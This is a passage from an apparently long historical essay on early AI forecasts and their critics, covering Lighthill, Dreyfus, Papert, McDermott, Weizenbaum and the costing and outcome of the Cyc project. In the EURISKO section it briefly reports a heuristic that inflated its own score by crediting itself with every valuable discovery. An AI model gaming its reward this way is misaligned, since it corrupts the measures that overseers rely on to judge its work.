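- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** computer models that help to explain brains and behaviour.

Lighthill found respectable though disappointing progress in automation and in brain research. He thought robot-building had done much worse and had not unified the field. He predicted that within 25 years the useful work would split off from the field, with some of it joining engineering and the rest joining psychology and biology. A general-purpose program, the field's long-term goal, seemed to him "as remote as ever".

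He singled out one general cause of disappointment, the failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. He was thinking of a program that has to combine items from a large store of knowledge. There are 161,700 ways to choose three facts from a hundred, and about 166 million ways to choose three from a thousand, so ten times as many facts give about a thousand times as many combinations. If the number of facts needed isn't known in advance, each added fact doubles the number of possible combinations.

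Lighthill accepted that heuristics reduced the combinatorial explosion, but argued that they did so by drawing on human intelligence. People had written the formula a chess program used to judge positions, and the computer contributed only speed and reliability. Even so, the best programs played at the level of an English county club player. The more detailed knowledge of one subject builders put into a program, the better it did, which Lighthill took as evidence against general methods.

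Minsky had already admitted part of this in 1968, when he wrote that the programs in his own collection worked best with exactly the facts they needed and would "bog down inexorably as the information files grow" (quoted by Dreyfus). But Lighthill did not calculate the size at which heuristics would stop working, and he sometimes extrapolated from present failures, as others had from successes. He wrote that machine reading of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but banks began using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. He also reported a consensus that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge, and that prediction held up better.

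Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but his report brought about the cuts in government support. According to the overview published with the online copy, it also led to a "massive loss of confidence" in the field that lasted almost a decade among British academics and at the research council. Some research continued, but Britain did not attempt another major programme until after a review meeting in September 1982.

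### The replies

The most basic objection was that Lighthill had left out the field's own purpose. McCarthy wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that AI's main scientific activity was, or should be, studying information and problem-solving independently of both applications and living brains. He argued that how one solves a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, and any solver must pick out the relevant part of what it knows. Someone who accepts this will not judge a chess program or a robot by whether it helps factories or biologists.

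McCarthy also wrote that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He conceded only that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. He did not think it was a defeat that people had to supply the knowledge. Finding ways to represent knowledge in a computer was itself very difficult, he argued, and most researchers thought they had to make progress on it before machines could acquire much knowledge for themselves.

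Lighthill had compared AI unfavourably with ordinary engineering, which had already produced an automatic landing system for aircraft. McCarthy pointed out that the system relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway. A machine that had to find an unprepared dirt strip, tell it apart from roads and avoid cows would need AI. McCarthy's reply is a good one, though he admitted that AI techniques were not nearly ready for the similar problem of driving a car.

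McCarthy said he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs had not improved on amateur play by 1978. He lost it that year, when the Scottish master David Levy beat the strongest program. But McCarthy had also written that he did not see how anyone could set a date after which failure at chess should count against the whole field.

Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's longest-established AI group, at Edinburgh, attacked the way Lighthill gathered his evidence. Lighthill's list of some fifty sources included McCarthy, Minsky, Nilsson and Raphael, but he had read their work without asking for their opinions, even though the American effort was at least twenty times as large as the British one. Michie also suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the experimental robots when he visited Edinburgh. Michie had an interest in the outcome, since British groups were asking for an expensive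 American computer, but his complaints were about facts that anyone could check.

Michie also argued that Lighthill had mistaken a piece of equipment for a science. Engineers build wind tunnels to test ideas about aerodynamics, and nobody would call "building wind tunnels" the link between aircraft design and the study of bird flight. Robots, he wrote, were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence that would apply to both machines and brains. He listed results that already belonged to this theory, including proofs about guided search, methods for ignoring hopeless branches and programs that formed new concepts from examples.

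The comparison strongly supports building small robots but only weakly supports making predictions from them. Engineers can use a model wing to predict how a full-sized one will behave because they know from aerodynamics how the forces change with size and speed. Michie conceded that the equivalent science in AI was "at a primitive stage". Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, cited the Hart, Nilsson and Raphael theorem as one general principle researchers had found, but did not expect many more.

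Sutherland came closest to addressing the question of size. Lighthill doubted that heuristics could cope with very large stores of knowledge, and Sutherland called this doubt "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. He was right that Lighthill had not proved his case, but for the same reason nobody could be confident that heuristics would be enough. Sutherland also admitted that nobody could yet see how to get a program to create its own heuristics. Until that problem was solved, people would have to write new heuristics for each subject, so the work would grow with the number of subjects.

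McCarthy thought Lighthill had "had his shot at AI and missed", but McCarthy also criticized the field. He said much of it suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would get a computer to do something new and publish a paper saying so, often without coherently explaining how the program worked. A reader of such a paper could not tell which parts of the method would still work on a larger problem.

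He also complained about researchers who invented a general scheme and believed it could handle any problem once given the specific knowledge. He cited GPS and PLANNER, the programming language whose ideas SHRDLU relied on. In both cases this belief had led to published predictions of what computers would achieve and when. McCarthy wrote that the goals might have been met if the inventors had been right about their schemes, but that they were mistaken. He expected that some such scheme would eventually prove adequate, and asked future inventors to be more guarded.

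## What did Dreyfus and critics inside the field say the designers had misunderstood?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, came to artificial intelligence through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert as a consultant to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. He concluded that they had shown computers could solve certain kinds of problem but had learned nothing about intelligence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared AI researchers to the alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

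### Early success, then stagnation

Dreyfus described a pattern of early success, high hopes and then failure in game playing, problem solving and translation. A well-known anthology of AI papers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flying to the moon.

Chess was Dreyfus's fullest example. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that could beat a weak player on a reduced six-by-six board. Two years later Newell, Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program, which they admitted was not fully debugged. Others soon claimed much more. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that machines could answer a master's moves with the right textbook replies into the middle game. In October 1960 the Newell, Shaw and Simon program lost in 35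 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. A reviewer praised the proof as one that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1965 they still were not.

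These cases are good evidence that claims had outrun results, but weaker evidence that the methods had reached a limit.

### What people could do and programs could not

Dreyfus tried to show that there was a limit by looking at how people avoid the problems that stopped the programs.

One of Dreyfus's examples was a chess player who was thinking aloud for Simon. The player noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, then worked through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and agreed that computers could do the second. Newell and his colleagues estimated that a person considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and every possible defender. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention without his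 considering any of them separately. He called this *fringe consciousness*. He also asked why a player who had found the rook by fast unconscious counting would then switch to slow conscious counting to finish. One possible answer is that the brain uses a quick, unreliable method first and a slow, careful one afterward, but no chess program of the time had a good quick method.

The next ability was telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had improved their program's problem-solving by having it plan. It first solved a simplified version of a logic problem, ignoring minor details such as the order of terms in "P or Q", and then used that solution as a guide to the real one. For this, they sorted their twelve rules into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus pointed out that they had done the sorting themselves, before the programming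 started, and he thought this was the part that took insight.

Dreyfus called the last basic ability *ambiguity tolerance*, which means interpreting a phrase only as precisely as the situation requires. A parent who says "Stand near me" to a child in a crowd may mean "press up against me", while a scientist who says it to another at Los Alamos may mean "stand a mile away". People also combine all of these abilities, for example when they recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, even if no single feature appears in all his paintings.

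Dreyfus then argued that a digital computer could never manage without these abilities. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A program could never finish checking every fact that could matter, but if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. He therefore expected computers to do well at tasks with simple, explicit rules, such as checkers or reading a typed page, and to make only a little progress in chess. He called everyday language and the recognition of varied, distorted patterns "totally intractable" for them.

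### Four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus blamed researchers' confidence on the assumption that all thinking breaks down into simple, definite operations. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he divided that assumption into four.

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, since a nerve cell either fires or does not, like a binary digit. Dreyfus argued that this does not make the brain digital, because the information may lie in how fast the cell fires. If ten impulses a second meant a dim light and fifty meant a bright one, no single impulse would stand for anything.

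The psychological assumption is that the mind follows a program, whatever the brain is made of. When Newell and Simon compared the steps GPS took with what a student said while solving the same problem, they found differences. They suggested that the student had taken some of the missing steps without mentioning them. Dreyfus objected that a process can fit a mathematical description without carrying out the calculation, just as planets stay in their orbits without solving differential equations.

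The epistemological assumption is that even if people do not follow rules, somebody could write rules that reproduce what they do. The philosopher Leibniz held a version of this view in the seventeenth century, writing that the unwritten skills of the trades were "at bottom just another theory". If so, an expert could write exact instructions that reproduce the skill of a cook who seasons by taste. Astronomers have written such rules for the motion of the planets, but Dreyfus thought it was a mistake to infer from the success of physics that anyone could do the same for human behaviour.

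The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each definite on its own. Danger in chess shows the difficulty with this assumption. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking, and whether a forced checkmate is possible. But to settle some of these questions, a player has to know which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought everyday facts depend on one another in the same way.

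A designer could give up the biological and psychological assumptions and still build a thinking machine, because the machine would not have to work the way people do. But a designer who plans to write out a mind's rules and facts by hand needs the other two assumptions; Minsky's count of facts, for instance, relied on both.

### Papert's reply and the chess match

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote the angriest reply. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he said that Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong and that some of the programs Dreyfus considered impossible could be written by a beginner.

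Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus asked whether computers could do a task, when he should have asked how well they could do it and how large a computer it would take. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory had "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Even if a task was too much for the machines of 1965, a machine with a million times their capacity might manage it.

Dreyfus's account of checkers supports the complaint. He said computers could handle checkers partly because a program could explore every possibility as far as twenty moves ahead. Papert suggested seven legal moves per position as a plausible average. At that average, looking twenty moves ahead would mean examining about 80 quadrillion sequences, which would take about 2,500 years at a million a second. The checkers programs did not do this, so exhaustive search could not explain why they were better than the chess programs.

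Papert also accused Dreyfus of taking the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. In Papert's example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. If a list of a million names is in alphabetical order, a program can look at the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain the right one, and repeat, finding the name in about twenty looks. This correction is fair, but it does not solve the main problem Dreyfus raised. Looking up a name is easy because the program is given the name to find, whereas the bettor has to work out which facts matter.

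Papert answered the racing example by arguing that people miss things too. Few bettors know about the horse's allergy, and sometimes losing to a better-informed person does not make a machine less intelligent than people in general. In his view, Dreyfus had shown at most that computers could not be infallible.

While Dreyfus's second paper on the subject, published in September 1967, was in press, Papert arranged for him to play chess against a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The program beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a phrase from the 1965 report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

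Dreyfus was right about the sentence, which is in the present tense. But he had also used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". Papert saw that this left Dreyfus with an awkward choice. If Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress, his evidence had proved misleading within about two years. If it did not count, the boundary might lie beyond what most people can do, and researchers had little reason to worry about it.

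### How later readers judged him

Later writers have judged Dreyfus much more kindly than Papert did. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Armstrong and colleagues quote, wrote that time had proved "the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments". He thought researchers might have acted on them much sooner if Dreyfus had been less aggressive.

Armstrong and his co-authors call several of Dreyfus's claims "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. They credit him with seeing that early optimism would fade, that ambiguous language would be very hard for computers, and that people and programs worked in very different ways. They think he went wrong mainly by pushing his conclusions to extremes, and that he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods.

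Muehlhauser had read conflicting accounts of Dreyfus and expected to side with his critics. After reading the 1965 report, he decided that its criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, and "for roughly the right reasons". He also found that few AI researchers had replied, and that those who did often misrepresented Dreyfus's argument. He did not publish a point-by-point defence of his verdict on the report, and he admitted that he could not know how he would have judged it without hindsight.

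It would have been hard at the time to recognize Dreyfus as a critic worth listening to. Armstrong and his co-authors note that he had no relevant technical expertise and was contradicting people who did. Other outsiders were also attacking the field, some with poor arguments. The librarian Mortimer Taube published a book in 1961 claiming that machine intelligence is ruled out by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading the book after four chapters, objects that if the theorem does not stop a brain from being intelligent, Taube needed to explain why it would stop a machine. Taube also said that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have any, but he gave little argument for the claim about computers.

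A sceptic can also be right by luck. In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, a forum version of Armstrong and his co-authors' analysis, one reader called Dreyfus a "stopped clock". If three-quarters of ambitious predictions fail, someone who always says no will be right three-quarters of the time without knowing anything. Armstrong answered that Dreyfus had also given correct reasons. Dreyfus also made some positive predictions. He expected progress on tasks with simple, explicit rules, and he recommended that people and computers work together, with a chess player choosing the promising area of the board and a machine counting out the moves. But computers could already do many of the tasks he expected them to do, so few of these predictions were risky.

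### Symbolic programs and digital computers

Dreyfus claimed that programs made of explicit rules, facts and heuristic search would not reach general intelligence. He also made the broader claim that digital computers would not reach it, and the two claims have fared very differently.

Dreyfus's claim about symbolic programs has held up well. No one has built a general-purpose AI system by writing out its rules and facts by hand, and that approach had the trouble with everyday language and vision that he expected. Chess is the main exception. Dreyfus thought that a program using heuristics would always lose some games that a person could win, because it would discard the winning moves, and that the available heuristics were far from good enough. Deep Blue later won partly by examining far more positions than he had imagined, as Papert's point about quantity would suggest.

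The claim about digital computers was wrong. By 2026, neural networks running on digital computers could translate ordinary prose, recognise faces and work out from context what an ambiguous sentence means. Each step is still a definite operation on numbers, but nobody writes a rule telling the network when "pen" means an enclosure. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the network usually gets such sentences right, and many weak cues can affect the answer without anyone listing them. This is close to what Dreyfus said fringe consciousness does, although it doesn't show that people do it the same way.

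Muehlhauser suggests that when Dreyfus wrote "digital computer", he often meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. This reading makes some passages more defensible, but not the whole argument. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could work directly toward building intelligent machines until "non-digital automata" existed, and in the 1967 paper that Papert quotes, he said outright that a digital computer could not behave intelligently.

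Dreyfus had already noticed the gap in this argument in 1965, when he accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, since the brain obeys physical laws and a computer can solve the equations that describe them. He dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take far too long. In 1972 he added that if the brain were a network of randomly connected neurons, there might be no program to find. He did not consider that a much cruder network, which copied neither the brain's chemistry nor its wiring, might learn to do the same tasks.

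Dreyfus quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who had written that the most important kind of learning was still untouched, because no program could create its own features, the properties it uses to tell one pattern from another. Dreyfus thought even this was too optimistic, because he saw a deeper problem in relying on lists of features at all. Selfridge and Neisser came closer to the answer, since learning features from examples instead of taking them from a programmer became a large part of how neural networks recognise images.

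By 1972 Dreyfus also thought that a computer was limited by having no body. Language models have no bodies, yet they hold conversations on most subjects, which shows that a machine can do a great deal of intellectual work without a body. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, so a mind may still need some contact with bodily experience to develop.

In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divided the field into two schools, one that took problem-solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, and another that took learning as its model and used statistics. Hubert's 1965 report would have aged better if it had distinguished between these two schools instead of between digital computers and some other kind of machine.

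### Shannon's doubts about the computers

Dreyfus thought that only one person in the field had understood the size of the problem: Claude Shannon, who had helped to propose the Dartmouth project. In panel remarks from 1961, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, Shannon described a friend's chart that ranked computer scientists by how closely they thought machines resembled brains. The friend had placed him "a little left of center", toward those who saw a close resemblance.

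Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain exactly, but the imitation might be very slow, and somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. He also noted that one wrong connection would usually make a computer of the day malfunction, while the brain kept working with many faulty parts. Those computers did one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's cells were active at once.

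He concluded that recognising patterns and translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". In such a machine, a group of parts would do each job, and no single part would have a simple job that anyone could describe. He expected suitable components within a decade, but thought the design might be "very difficult for humans to invent".

This is a good description of a neural network, in which learned information is spread over many settings. Shannon was less right about the need for a new computer. A digital machine can run such a network as software, although the chips that made large networks practical do many operations at once, as he thought the brain did. His condition about exact description turned out to be easier to meet than it sounds, because programmers have to describe the learning procedure exactly but not the network that results.

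Shannon did not foresee when or how this would happen. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing very spectacular from simulated nerve cells unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was still more tentative than Dreyfus, saying that a different machine might be needed without claiming that the existing kind would fail.

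### McDermott and the names of programs

Drew McDermott, the AI researcher who later chaired the 1984 panel, thought his colleagues were misleading themselves with words. In a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he complained that programmers gave their routines names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the routines did what their names implied. A programmer who calls the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood.

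An invented program for moving blocks shows how the test works:

| Original name | New name | What the routine does |
|---|---|---|
| UNDERSTAND | G0034 | Checks whether a sentence fits the pattern "put X on Y" |
| GOAL | G0035 | Stores the words that took the place of X and Y |
| ACHIEVE | G0036 | Finds both words in a list of objects and moves the first object onto the second |

With the new names, the program runs exactly as before. It moves the block when given "Put the red block on the box", but when given "Put the blame on the weather", it searches its list for an object called "the blame". This looks like a small gap in the vocabulary of a program that basically understands English if we read the original names, but the new names make it clear that this is what anyone would expect from a routine that matches patterns.

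Renaming a program stops its name from counting as evidence of understanding, so the programmer has to point to what the program does. It does not prove that the program lacks understanding. McDermott also suggested renaming the General Problem Solver, whose name he thought had caused a lot of needless excitement, to "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

This mattered for estimates of what a general machine would need, because a designer who has a routine called UNDERSTAND may assume that the machine already understands and needs only a larger vocabulary. Armstrong and colleagues find a similar point in the philosopher John Searle's 1980 attack on AI. SHRDLU used words such as "red", "block" and "pick up", but these labels gave it no understanding of those things outside its table top.

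McDermott was defending the field as well as criticising it. He wrote in the same essay that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", and therefore close to crackpottery.

### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had seen non-programmers make the same mistake. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by reusing a person's own words in its replies. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found the words "you" and "me", took the text between them, and replied, "What makes you think I hate you", although it had no information about hatred. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

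A convincing conversation with ELIZA was therefore very poor evidence of how much more a machine would need in order to understand people. Weizenbaum had explained in his paper how the program worked, hoping to dispel the illusion that it understood its users. He was disturbed when some psychiatrists saw the program as the start of automated therapy.

His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, added two objections. He argued that people learn much of what they know by having a body, growing up among other people and being treated as one of them. He thought a machine without that experience might become intelligent, but its intelligence would be alien to human concerns. If he was right, a machine meant to understand people would need experience that no designer had included in an estimate. Language models have weakened this objection, since they learn a great deal about human concerns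 from text alone.

His other objection was moral. He thought people should not hand over certain work, such as a judge's or a therapist's, however well a machine could do it. The objection would still apply to machines with more memory or better programs.

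## What happened when Cyc's builders costed a plan and carried it out?

Bar-Hillel had called the idea of giving a machine a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". In 1984 Douglas Lenat left his post at Stanford to build something close to one. His project, Cyc, was meant to hold the facts in an encyclopedia along with the common sense that its writers take for granted. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gave an estimate of the labour, a schedule and a list of signs that the project was failing. Work on Cyc continued for about four decades, making it the fullest test so far of an estimate of what a general machine would require.

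### Two programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat's doctoral thesis of 1976 described AM, the Automated Mathematician. He gave it 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics for deciding which ideas to explore. One heuristic was to try a slightly looser version of any concept that had very few examples. AM kept a list of tasks, always did the one with the highest score, and added new concepts and tasks as it went. It arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It then stopped making discoveries, fell back on elementary arithmetic, and halted when no task on its list scored high enough.

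AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, so Lenat wrote a successor, EURISKO, that could also change its own heuristics. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a science-fiction war game, and won the tournament with 96 ships against opponents who typically had about twenty large ones. But he had removed its bad rules every morning, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent. One heuristic had earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable result. Like AM, EURISKO eventually stopped producing new ideas.

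Lenat concluded that people keep finding ideas because they can draw analogies from everything else they know. In an example from Lenat and colleagues, a doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an enemy army and try to contain it. A program that knows only set theory has no other subject to draw analogies from.

AM and EURISKO are good evidence that a stock of heuristics eventually stops producing discoveries. They are weaker evidence that the programs needed common sense, because Lenat had not tried adding it to either one. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown had also offered a different explanation. They argued that AM did well partly because small changes to a short program in Lisp, the language it used, often produce interesting mathematics, whereas small changes to a heuristic usually produce nonsense. If so, part of the problem was how the programs represented ideas, which more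 facts would not necessarily fix.

### Entering a fact

The team's worked example was a three-sentence encyclopedia article on coke, the fuel. Cyc at first stored knowledge in frames, one for each concept, with named slots to fill in. In the frame for coke, the team wrote that it is a solid fuel that is gray, porous and hard. "Hard" was a problem because coke is hard compared with coal but not with steel. The team therefore added a new kind of slot for qualities that are relative to a class of things. They described the heating of coal without air in a separate frame.

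Next they moved facts that applied to more than coke to a more general frame, so that nobody would have to enter them again for another fuel or industrial process. Finally they wrote down what the article left out, for instance that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that people run an industrial process only if the product is worth more than what goes into it. They were surprised by how much of this knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

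They expected such knowledge to make other programs less brittle. A medical program might have the rule that if a doctor asks about a symptom and the patient says yes, the patient has that symptom. Cyc would contain the facts that asking a question is a kind of communication, and that communication fails if someone misunderstands, misremembers or does not want to tell the truth. It could then infer the exceptions to the rule without a programmer listing them.

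### A paragraph a day

The team planned to encode about 400 articles themselves, one of each distinct type. Lions and tigers counted as one type, but cheese and cheesemaking as two. Then, from 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would add the other 99 per cent by copying the frames for a similar article and changing whatever differed. To enter Britannia metal, for example, someone would copy pewter. A one-volume desk encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and the team assumed that each person would enter a paragraph a day:

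30,000 paragraphs ÷ 1 paragraph a day = 30,000 working days, or about 150 person-years

The conversion is right if a year has 200 working days. Spread over five years, the work needs thirty people, in the middle of the planned range. But the 150 person-years cover only the people entering articles, not the slower work on the first 400 articles and the first half of the common sense. In a mid-term report published in 1990, Lenat and R. V. Guha recalled the plan as two person-centuries of work, which would leave about fifty person-years for everything else.

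In later retellings, Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need 250,000 rules, but the labour is given as 350 person-years in some and 1,000 in others. None of these numbers is in the 1985 article, although Lenat himself later dated that article to 1986. Because the labour figures for the same number of rules differ almost threefold, the published estimate of 150 person-years is a safer baseline.

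The team called a paragraph a day conservative but gave no timings to support this. The rate depended on copying and editing, which would be quick only if encoding the first articles had already added most of the common-sense knowledge. In 1985 the average new article still needed dozens of new common-sense frames. The estimate relied on the team's guess that this would level off at about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles, a drop of more than two hundredfold that nobody had yet seen. The whole encyclopedia would need 3,000 new common-sense frames at 0.1 per article, and 720,000 at two dozen.

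### The tests the team set

Lenat and colleagues listed eight goals and said what they would do if they missed each one, which few other designers of the period did. Readers can check some of these goals against two later accounts, a progress report titled *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) and *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023).

| Goal in 1985 | Sign of failure | Outcome |
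|---|---|---|
| A stable language for representing knowledge | New articles keep forcing changes | Missed at first; the team replaced frames with formal logic by the late 1980s |
| A graphical interface | Entry is no faster than with a text editor | The team built helpful tools, but the later accounts give no speed comparison |
| Useful analogies | Analogies rarely help the people entering knowledge or rescue a stuck program | The later accounts give no measurement |
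| One article of each of 400 types, about 10,000 frames | Not within reach after a few years | Cyc passed the size, with about 100,000 concepts by 1995; coverage of the types is unclear |
| New common-sense entries fall from dozens per article to about 0.1 | The rate does not come down | The later accounts give no rate |
| A large group of lightly trained people entering knowledge | They work slowly or use terms inconsistently | Missed; logicians and programmers built the knowledge base |
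| The whole encyclopedia in roughly a decade | Not even close by then | The team changed its target |
| Better performance from other programs connected to Cyc | No improvement | Customers used Cyc, but systematic results are missing |

The first row of the table undermines the plan's assumption that the field had long understood representation and inference well enough to do the job. Frames handle "coke is gray" well, but Lenat found them awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for statements about what one country believes another country wants. The team had said in 1985 that if the language kept changing, a fundamental redesign would be needed, and it did redesign the language.

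The change of target matters more for judging the estimate. By 1995 Lenat was describing Cyc's contents as statements too obvious for an encyclopedia to print, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat and Marcus explain that Cyc's staff found these statements by taking random pieces of text and looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that the head is the horse's because barns do not have heads. A staff member would generalise this to "animals have heads", write it in logic and enter it into Cyc.

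This change was sensible because the printed facts were the easy part. But the team now counted assertions instead of articles, and so lost its best test of whether common sense is small enough to write down, which was the number of new entries each article needed. A fall to 0.1 would have been good evidence that it is, and a rate stuck in the dozens would have been good evidence against it.

The team had warned that it could be fatal to keep failing to make use of a large group of people. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, because the work lost coherence and reporting chains grew longer. The 1985 calculation treats person-years as interchangeable, so doubling the staff halves the time. If a project like this can use at most about fifty people, 2,000 person-years of work takes forty years, however much money a sponsor offers.

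### How far over the estimate?

By 1995, after eleven years, the project had used about 100 person-years, according to Lenat, and people had entered roughly a million axioms by hand. It had averaged about nine people, while the plan called for 10 to 50 on data entry alone from 1988. The decade had passed without the promised result, but the project had so far used only two-thirds of the estimated 150 person-years, or half of the estimated two person-centuries.

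In 2023, Lenat and Marcus put the total at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, had claimed in 2021 that there were more than 25 million assertions. Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc* gives 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million.

The project took thirteen times the labour in the published estimate, or ten times the two person-centuries. It lasted about 39 years, nearly four times the planned decade. The 1985 article gives no dollar budget to compare with the $200 million. These ratios somewhat overstate the planners' error, because much of the later work went into things they had not estimated, including products for customers. They also understate it, because the project never reached the point at which Cyc could learn mostly by itself.

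The number of assertions is a poor measure of what the labour achieved. Thirty million assertions in 2,000 person-years is about eight minutes each, if people work 2,000 hours a year. Yet Cyc's developers once estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to get it from a person and test it. At that rate, thirty million rules would have taken 20,000 person-years, so most assertions must have taken much less time than a carefully tested rule. Lenat called the exact number a red herring. A single rule that different professions are usually separate replaces a million rules like "Surgeons are rarely masons".

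### Too little knowledge or the wrong design?

Cyc may have fallen short because it needed more knowledge than its builders estimated, or because no amount of hand-entered knowledge would have been enough. Cyc's builders got more resources than they had asked for, but nobody supplied the resources for most other early designs, so there is little evidence either way for those.

Cyc's builders were wrong about how much knowledge it would need. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the plan had been to enter a million axioms by hand. These would form a critical mass, and from the mid-1990s Cyc would add to its knowledge through language understanding and machine learning. Cyc had a million axioms by then. In 1991 Lenat hoped to reach the turning point in 1994 or 1995, at about ten million facts, and around 2001 he looked forward to 100 million by 2007. Cyc eventually passed one million and ten million, but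 in 2023 people were still checking every axiom by hand before it went in. It never reached 100 million, so a defender could still say that it needed more.

Lenat and colleagues also expected entering knowledge to get easier as Cyc grew, writing, "The more we know, the more we can learn." Up to 1995, the project produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year. From then until 2023 it produced about 15,000 per person-year, based on Liu's total. That is a 50% improvement over 28 years, about what a team might gain from practice and better software. The comparison is rough because assertions vary in difficulty and some of the later labour went into other work. Still, if Cyc's existing knowledge had made it easier to add more as expected, the rate should have risen much more.

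Reasoning was another problem. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls that Lenat at first seemed to think the main difficulty was searching for correct inferences. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on anything in the knowledge base. Lenat later noticed that the prover, called as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. He turned it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

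Cyc relied instead on specialised reasoners, each written for one kind of problem, such as balancing a chemical equation. It had 20 of them in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. The 150 person-years did not include this work, which grows with the number of subjects. Lighthill had warned in 1973 that search would become unmanageable as a store of knowledge grew, and what happened to the theorem prover supports his warning.

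In 1985 the team costed a design that would apply known methods of inference to a large enough store of facts. That design almost certainly could not have reached general intelligence by adding facts alone. Whether the later design could have done so with far more facts and reasoners is still open. Dreyfus would have doubted it, because he thought everyday facts depend on one another too much to list separately. Cyc's builders ran into a similar problem. Lenat notes that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but that this is wrong during heart surgery and in total darkness. The builders therefore attached each assertion to the contexts in which it holds, and by 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus could see this as the start of an endless list, while Lenat considered it good engineering.

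Language models later learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, so entering it by hand was not the only way to get it into a computer.

### Liu's verdict and Lenat's defence

Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and that there is still no evidence that it is generally intelligent. The essay's abstract, quoted in the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), adds that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came. Liu also says the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse.

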